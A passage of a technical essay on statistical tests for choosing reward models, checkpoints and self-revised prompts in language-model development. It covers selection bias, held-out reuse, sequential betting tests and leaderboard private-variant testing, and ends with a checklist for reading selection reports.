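3. In stage 1 they train the language model three times with each shortlisted reward model and three times with the incumbent, using a different seed each time. This takes 15 runs.
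4. They choose one reward model.
5. In stage 2 they train six more times with the chosen reward model and six more times with the incumbent, using new seeds. This takes 12 runs.
6. They calculate a p-value from the run averages in each stage, correct the stage 1 p-value for the four candidates, and combine the stages as before.

Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 1.3 points in both stages, and the chosen reward model leads the incumbent by 2.0 points in stage 1 and 1.6 points in stage 2. The p-values below come from a $t$-test, which accounts for the standard deviation being estimated from so few runs. Stage 1 has three of the nine runs for each reward model, so the squared weights are 1/3 and 2/3.

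| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per reward model | 3 | 6 |
| Lead over the incumbent | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
| One-sided p-value | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| p-value for all four candidates (Bonferroni) | 0.178 | – |
| Score used in the combination | 0.92 | 1.89 |

The combined score is $\sqrt{1/3} \times 0.92 + \sqrt{2/3} \times 1.89 = 2.08$, with a p-value of 0.019, so the developer can declare an improvement. Stage 2 alone would have narrowly missed the 0.025 level.

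The $t$-test assumes that results are roughly normally distributed across runs, and that every reward model in stage 1 has the same variance. Collapses violate both assumptions. A permutation test, which counts how many ways of relabelling the runs would give a lead at least as large, requires neither. But with three runs against three, its p-value can't go below 1/20, or 0.2 after correcting for four candidates. With six against six it can reach 1/924, so most of the evidence would have to come from stage 2.

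Training runs that collapse have to stay in the analysis. A developer who reruns them until they succeed, or uses the test items to pick which checkpoint to report for each run, is choosing again after seeing the outcome. If the plan is to stop training at the best checkpoint, the developer should pick it using separate items and the same rule for both reward models.

The design takes 27 training runs, whereas training nine times with each of the 13 original candidates and the incumbent would take 126. But 27 runs still require far more compute than scoring a few checkpoints. Shang and colleagues used four H100 GPUs per run for their larger language models, which had only 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. A developer training a large model may have enough compute for only one run per reward model, and then no number of test items can support a general claim about the reward models. The developer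 can still test whether the particular model they trained is better than the incumbent model, as with any checkpoint.

Running more seeds also doesn't show whether the result holds for other language models. The internlm2-1.8b reward model raised the quality of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 0.220 but lowered that of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945, although its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8% both times. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, it had the lowest accuracy of six reward models but produced the second-best language model. A developer who wants to recommend a reward model for general use has to repeat the comparison on several language models, and the relevant sample size is then the number of language models.

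## Selections that were never planned as tests

The two-stage designs for checkpoints and reward models both begin with a written plan, but most selections in model development probably have none. A team trains for a few weeks, checks scores, changes things and ships whatever looks best. If someone later asks whether the improvement is real, some of the information a combination test needs may no longer exist.

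### What a plan has to fix

The choice itself can be informal, because a closed combination test controls false positives however the team chooses. An engineer who keeps the second-best checkpoint because its answers read better has therefore broken no rule. The plan has to fix everything around the choice:

- the complete list of candidates
- the comparator and the outcome
- the weights of the two stages
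- the significance level
- a source of stage 2 items that nobody touches before the choice

More generally, Gao and colleagues say that to control the marginal error rate, investigators must specify the family of hypotheses and enough of the testing procedure to justify the rate. Picking a comparator or outcome afterwards enlarges that family. For example, comparing one checkpoint with two possible incumbents on three benchmarks involves six tests. If the team reports only the most favourable result, a Bonferroni correction must multiply its p-value by six.

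### Which step fails

The joint hypothesis in stage 1 has to cover every candidate the team might have kept, including any it didn't record. Suppose a team tries 27 checkpoints, all exactly as good as the incumbent, and reports the winner as if it had been the only one. If the checkpoints' leads over the incumbent have a correlation of 0.5, an uncorrected test gives a false positive 24% of the time when the selection items are the only evidence, and 8% when they make up a fifth of it. The team could correct for this if it kept count, but an outside reader can't, because the winner's scores don't show how many checkpoints were tried.

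A candidate that the team designed after studying the selection results violates the validity proof's assumption that the arm is fixed, because different selection items would have led to a different candidate. The team may have fitted the candidate to quirks of the items it studied, so the p-value on those items can be too small even if the candidate is useless.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that a correction is still possible if the team learned very little from the items. If the team has received only ten yes-or-no answers, there are at most 1,024 possible sets of answers, and each leads to one next candidate. Multiplying the p-value by 1,024 is then enough to correct for the selection. A team that has read individual questions and wrong answers has learned far more than ten bits, and the multiplier becomes too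 large to be useful.

*Training continued after the choice.* If the team picks a checkpoint, trains it for another week and tests the result, the stage 1 score belongs to one model and the stage 2 score to another. A combination test could then reject only the hypothesis that neither model beats the incumbent, while the claim concerns the second model. The evidence for that claim has to come from scoring the finished model on items that played no part in its training. (Chen and Li's theorem does allow further training on a chosen model, but there the chosen model is the control and the team fixes the training recipe beforehand.)

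**Weights set afterwards**

*A gated group sequential design for seamless Phase II/III trial* (2022) compares eight sets of weights and finds lower power when stage 1 gets the smaller weight. It still requires investigators to fix the weights in advance, before anyone knows how many events each stage will supply.

Hu and Tang give an example from their own work on self-improving language models. They ran four repetitions of an experiment, looked at the results, ran four more, and combined the two batches by the inverse normal method. On one task, the two-sided p-values were 0.69 and 0.03, and the combined one-sided p-value was 0.033. They call the combined result exploratory because they chose the equal weights and the one-sided direction after both batches had finished. The most favourable weights would have given about 0.014 from the same data. Running the second batch after seeing the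 first would have been harmless if they had already fixed the weights and direction and would not have claimed success on the first batch alone.

*Repeated attempts until one passes.* A 2.5% level covers one test. A team that tests a new, useless candidate every week, with fresh items each time, has a 22% chance of at least one false positive within ten weeks and a better than even chance within 28. Each test is valid, but the team reports only the one that passed. The team could divide the level in advance, using half of what remains for each test, so that the total never exceeds 2.5%. The first test would then use 1.25%, but the tenth would need a p-value below about 0.00002.

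### When training does the searching

Reinforcement learning against a reward model changes the language model's parameters a little with each update, in the direction of higher reward, and ends at a model that nobody had listed as a candidate beforehand. A correction for the number of arms would have to count every model that training could have reached. One billion 16-bit parameters allow $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different settings, and no realistic p-value would still be significant after being multiplied by that number.

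Learning theory offers an alternative to counting. Dwork and colleagues explain that if a sample is large enough to guarantee accurate scores for every function in a class of limited complexity, it doesn't matter how the analyst searched the class. But for a model with billions of parameters and an evaluation of a few thousand items, this guarantee would almost certainly be too weak to use.

Even a perfect correction for luck would not address over-optimization, which is the larger problem. Testing on more prompts would reduce the luck but not the reward model's systematic errors, so even a higher reward with a very small p-value is not evidence of better answers.

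The team can still test the finished model. It freezes the model, draws items that were not used in training, and compares the model with the incumbent on those items, using a grader other than the reward model. The p-value from this comparison is valid however the model was produced, because the proof assumes only a fixed model and new items. If the team saved several checkpoints during the run, these again form a short list, and the team can run the ordinary two-stage test on them with selection items that were not used in training.

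### A loop that keeps whatever scores better

In experiments published in October 2026, Hu and Tang measured what happens when several of these conditions fail together. They ran loops in which a language model rewrites its own instruction. Each round, the model sees the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The loop scores all four on the selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Over 20 rounds, the loop scores up to 80 candidates on the same items, and most of those candidates depend on earlier results. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 items that the loop never used.

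Their preplanned main study had 336 runs, most of them using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The wrong answers shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Each row below averages eight runs per set size.

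| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | The same, 64 items | The same, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

With 16 selection items, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high compared with held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the excess shrank to between 1 and 5 points. On Banking77, the score in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set made the reported score more accurate on every task, although the change on Banking77 just missed significance. The larger set led to clearly better instructions only on TREC.

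The problem isn't confined to small models or one-sentence starting instructions. Hu and Tang also examined GEPA, a published prompt optimizer that keeps the program with the best score on a validation set. They started it from a program that GEPA had already optimized and gave it 16 validation items. The validation scores implied a gain of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, and the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1. (The paper that introduced GEPA reports separate test sets, so this doesn't cast doubt on its published results.)

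### Stricter rules did not help

A natural response is to accept a change only when the evidence is strong. Hu and Tang compared the greedy rule, which keeps any improvement in score, with three stricter rules. The first accepts a change only if the exact test of repairs against breakages is significant at the 5% level. The second picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and keeps it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. The third uses pilot runs to estimate how often rewrites help, and accepts a change only if its expected true effect is positive. The table totals each rule's results with 16 selection items across all four combinations of model and task, 32 runs per rule.

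| Rule | Changes accepted | Harmful on held-out items | Average held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 7.2 points |
| Exact test at 5% | 3 | 0 | 2.0 points |
| Choose on one half, confirm on the other | 31 | 5 | 5.6 points |
| Threshold from pilot runs | 50 | 15 | 5.0 points |

The exact test accepted very few changes, none of them harmful. With 16 items it needs at least five repairs and no breakages, a measured gain of 31 points. On TREC, where real gains were available, this strict requirement lost 7.4 points of held-out accuracy with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. On Banking77, where few rewrites helped, the test accepted no rewrites and lost no accuracy. The other two rules also ended below greedy acceptance on average, but chance could explain those differences. With 64 items, greedy acceptance still had the highest average gain, though not on every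 task.

These rules improve single decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed decisions one at a time, each on 16 freshly drawn items, the greedy rule lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and the threshold from pilot runs did 0.77 points better than the greedy rule. But this advantage disappeared over whole runs on reused items.

Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call lock-in. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score on the reused items, and the greedy rule automatically becomes stricter because later candidates have to beat that score. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. With 16 items, when the incumbent had already won on the same items, accepted changes overstated their gain by an average of 5.2 points, while the noise model predicts 9.7 for fresh items. In a small side experiment with three runs per arm, redrawing the selection set every round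 doubled the number of accepted changes and lowered the final gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points. But Hu and Tang did not isolate the mechanism, and lucky incumbents may not block many worthwhile changes, since almost no late rewrites improved held-out accuracy by more than the measurement error.

A false-positive rate measures how often useless changes are accepted, but not how often good ones are rejected. That suits drug approval, where a mistake exposes many patients to a useless treatment and is hard to reverse. A loop can replace a bad instruction in the next round, and on TREC at least three quarters of the first rewrites were real improvements, so missing one was a substantial loss. It therefore makes sense to let the loop accept changes freely, and to control errors when someone makes a claim about the result. The combination test already works this way, allowing any selection rule before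 a strict final test. If every accepted change goes straight to users, or could weaken a safeguard, accepting a change amounts to making a claim about it, and each one needs its own test.

For the final claim, Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last instructions on items that the loop never used. With 64 such items, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item loop uses to score its candidates. This scoring removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still close to the average true gain of 6.2 points, so confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

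### Confirming on the other half

A team that selects a candidate using one random half of its items and runs a proper test on the other half is using the stage-2-only test described earlier, with the same guarantee and the same loss of power. The guarantee covers only one use of the second half, because once the team has seen that result and designs another candidate, both halves have influenced the search.

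The rule in Hu and Tang's loops was weaker than this even in the first round. It required only a higher score on the second half, not a significantly higher one, and a useless candidate can score higher nearly half the time.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

A fixed test also fails if the team keeps adding items until the result looks good. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) avoids this with a test based on betting. A bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes half of the current total on each item where the two models disagree. A repair multiplies the total by 1.5, and a breakage multiplies it by 0.5. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1/20. The team can therefore check after every item and accept the candidate once the total reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. For a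 2.5% limit, the threshold is 40.

This protection reduces power, especially for small gains. If half the money is staked each time, the total grows in the long run only if more than 63% of the disagreements are repairs. The 1,600 fresh items in the earlier worked example gave 92 repairs and 68 breakages, so 57.5% of the disagreements were repairs, and the game would end with about 0.00005 units. Even the best constant stake, which nobody could have known beforehand, would leave only about 6 units. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.029 on the same items.

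ZayxShawn tried PACE on small Qwen models that revise their own prompts, using 40 reused items to decide on changes and 120 separate items to check them. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. Greedy acceptance accepted about three changes per run, of which 30–42% brought no gain on the separate items. PACE accepted only the real improvement. When no real improvement was available, greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and PACE averaged less than one.

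An ordinary paired test of fixed size did equally well in the first experiment and nearly as well in the second, so most of the benefit came from testing at all. The known improvement was also very large, at more than 50 points. Greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points in the second experiment. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs but not in their planned ones.

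The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a hundred useless candidates could produce up to five false positives on average. ZayxShawn makes no formal claim about a whole run. Hu and Tang add that picking the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing the items in later rounds, removes even the guarantee for a single candidate.

In the betting test, one divided by the largest amount of money reached is a valid p-value. A team could use it as the stage 2 p-value in a planned combination test and decide along the way how many fresh items to score.

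### Freezing a shortlist

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for reporting results after an automatic search over prompts or programs.

1. The search ends, and the team freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. The team takes a pool of items that the search never used and splits it at random into two parts.
3. It scores the shortlist on the first part and converts the scores into weights, with higher weights for better candidates.
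4. It applies these weights to the candidates' scores on the second part.
5. It repeats this for several random splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.

A bootstrap over items then gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the final scores, without rerunning the search.

The result describes a procedure that scores the shortlisted prompts on new items and then deploys one at random according to the weights, rather than a single winning prompt. The proof covers large pools of items, with the completed search and the shortlist held fixed. It requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, because a rule that always picks the top scorer can jump between candidates when they are nearly tied. In simulations close to such ties, the intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time with the top-scorer rule and 93.7–96.0% of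 the time with smooth weights.

The main experiments make each weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, with scores between 0 and 1. Two candidates with 40% and 30% accuracy then get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. This rule barely favors the better candidate, so the reported number is close to the average of the shortlist. A developer who will ship the top candidate needs a rule that favors higher scores much more strongly.

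On mathematics and law questions, the winner's score on the evaluation pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's target, depending on the subject and the search method. This reported bias is partly luck and partly the real difference between the best candidate and something close to the average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes the two, and they separately compare each method with its own target.

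### Holdouts with limited access

Dwork and colleagues address the reuse of held-out items directly, by restricting what an analyst can learn from them. They show the danger of reuse on data with random labels and 10,000 random attributes, using 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 held out. The analyst keeps attributes that seem to predict the label in both sets, then combines 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set is over 63%, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new data.

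Their method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new classifier, the program compares the training average with the held-out average. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero. The noise limits how much any single held-out item influences the answers, which keeps the analyst from fitting later questions to those items. In the experiment on pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

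Theorem 25 in the paper guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the budget runs out, even if the analyst bases each question on all the previous answers. The result is mainly theoretical because it requires so many items. For 100 questions, a budget of 10, and answers within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million held-out items. If the analyst had listed the 100 candidates beforehand, a standard bound would require about 1,700. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment adds far less noise than the proof requires.

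A language model's accuracy on its training data may be far above its true accuracy, and then almost every question would use up some of the budget. The theorem also allows other sources for the first estimate, so a developer could use the selection set instead of the training set.

### Variants tested in private

Outsiders can't apply any of these corrections unless they know what a developer tried. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models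 on the leaderboard.

To see how much luck could contribute to a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. That difference is within the reported intervals of roughly ±20 points. A company exploits this noise by submitting more variants. With intervals that wide, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

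Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Here, choosing the higher-scoring one may also bring a real improvement. Singh and colleagues simulated this case too, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

Private testing can also compromise later evaluations, because companies receive the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues could collect 19.4% of prompts with three variants on the site, compared with 5.9% with one. When they replaced 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

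"The Leaderboard Illusion" calls for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Publishing every score would give readers the number of candidates they need for a Bonferroni correction, but that count would still leave out variants a company tested only in-house.

### A checklist for reading a selection report

1. How many candidates did the developer score, including the ones it dropped? Multiply the winner's selection p-value by that number. If nobody knows the number, ignore the selection score as evidence.
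2. Did anyone create or retrain a candidate after seeing selection results? If so, rely only on items that came into use later.
3. Is the model on offer the exact copy that the developer tested?
4. Does a dated plan name the comparator and the outcome? If not, look for results against other plausible comparators, such as the last checkpoint.
5. Has anyone used the final items before, for training, for choosing or in an earlier round?
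6. How many earlier attempts failed the same test?
7. If the report pools two stages, when did the developer fix the weights? Check the p-value from stage 2 alone.
8. After reinforcement learning, did a grader other than the reward model judge the final answers?
9. How large is the gain on fresh items, and what is its standard error?
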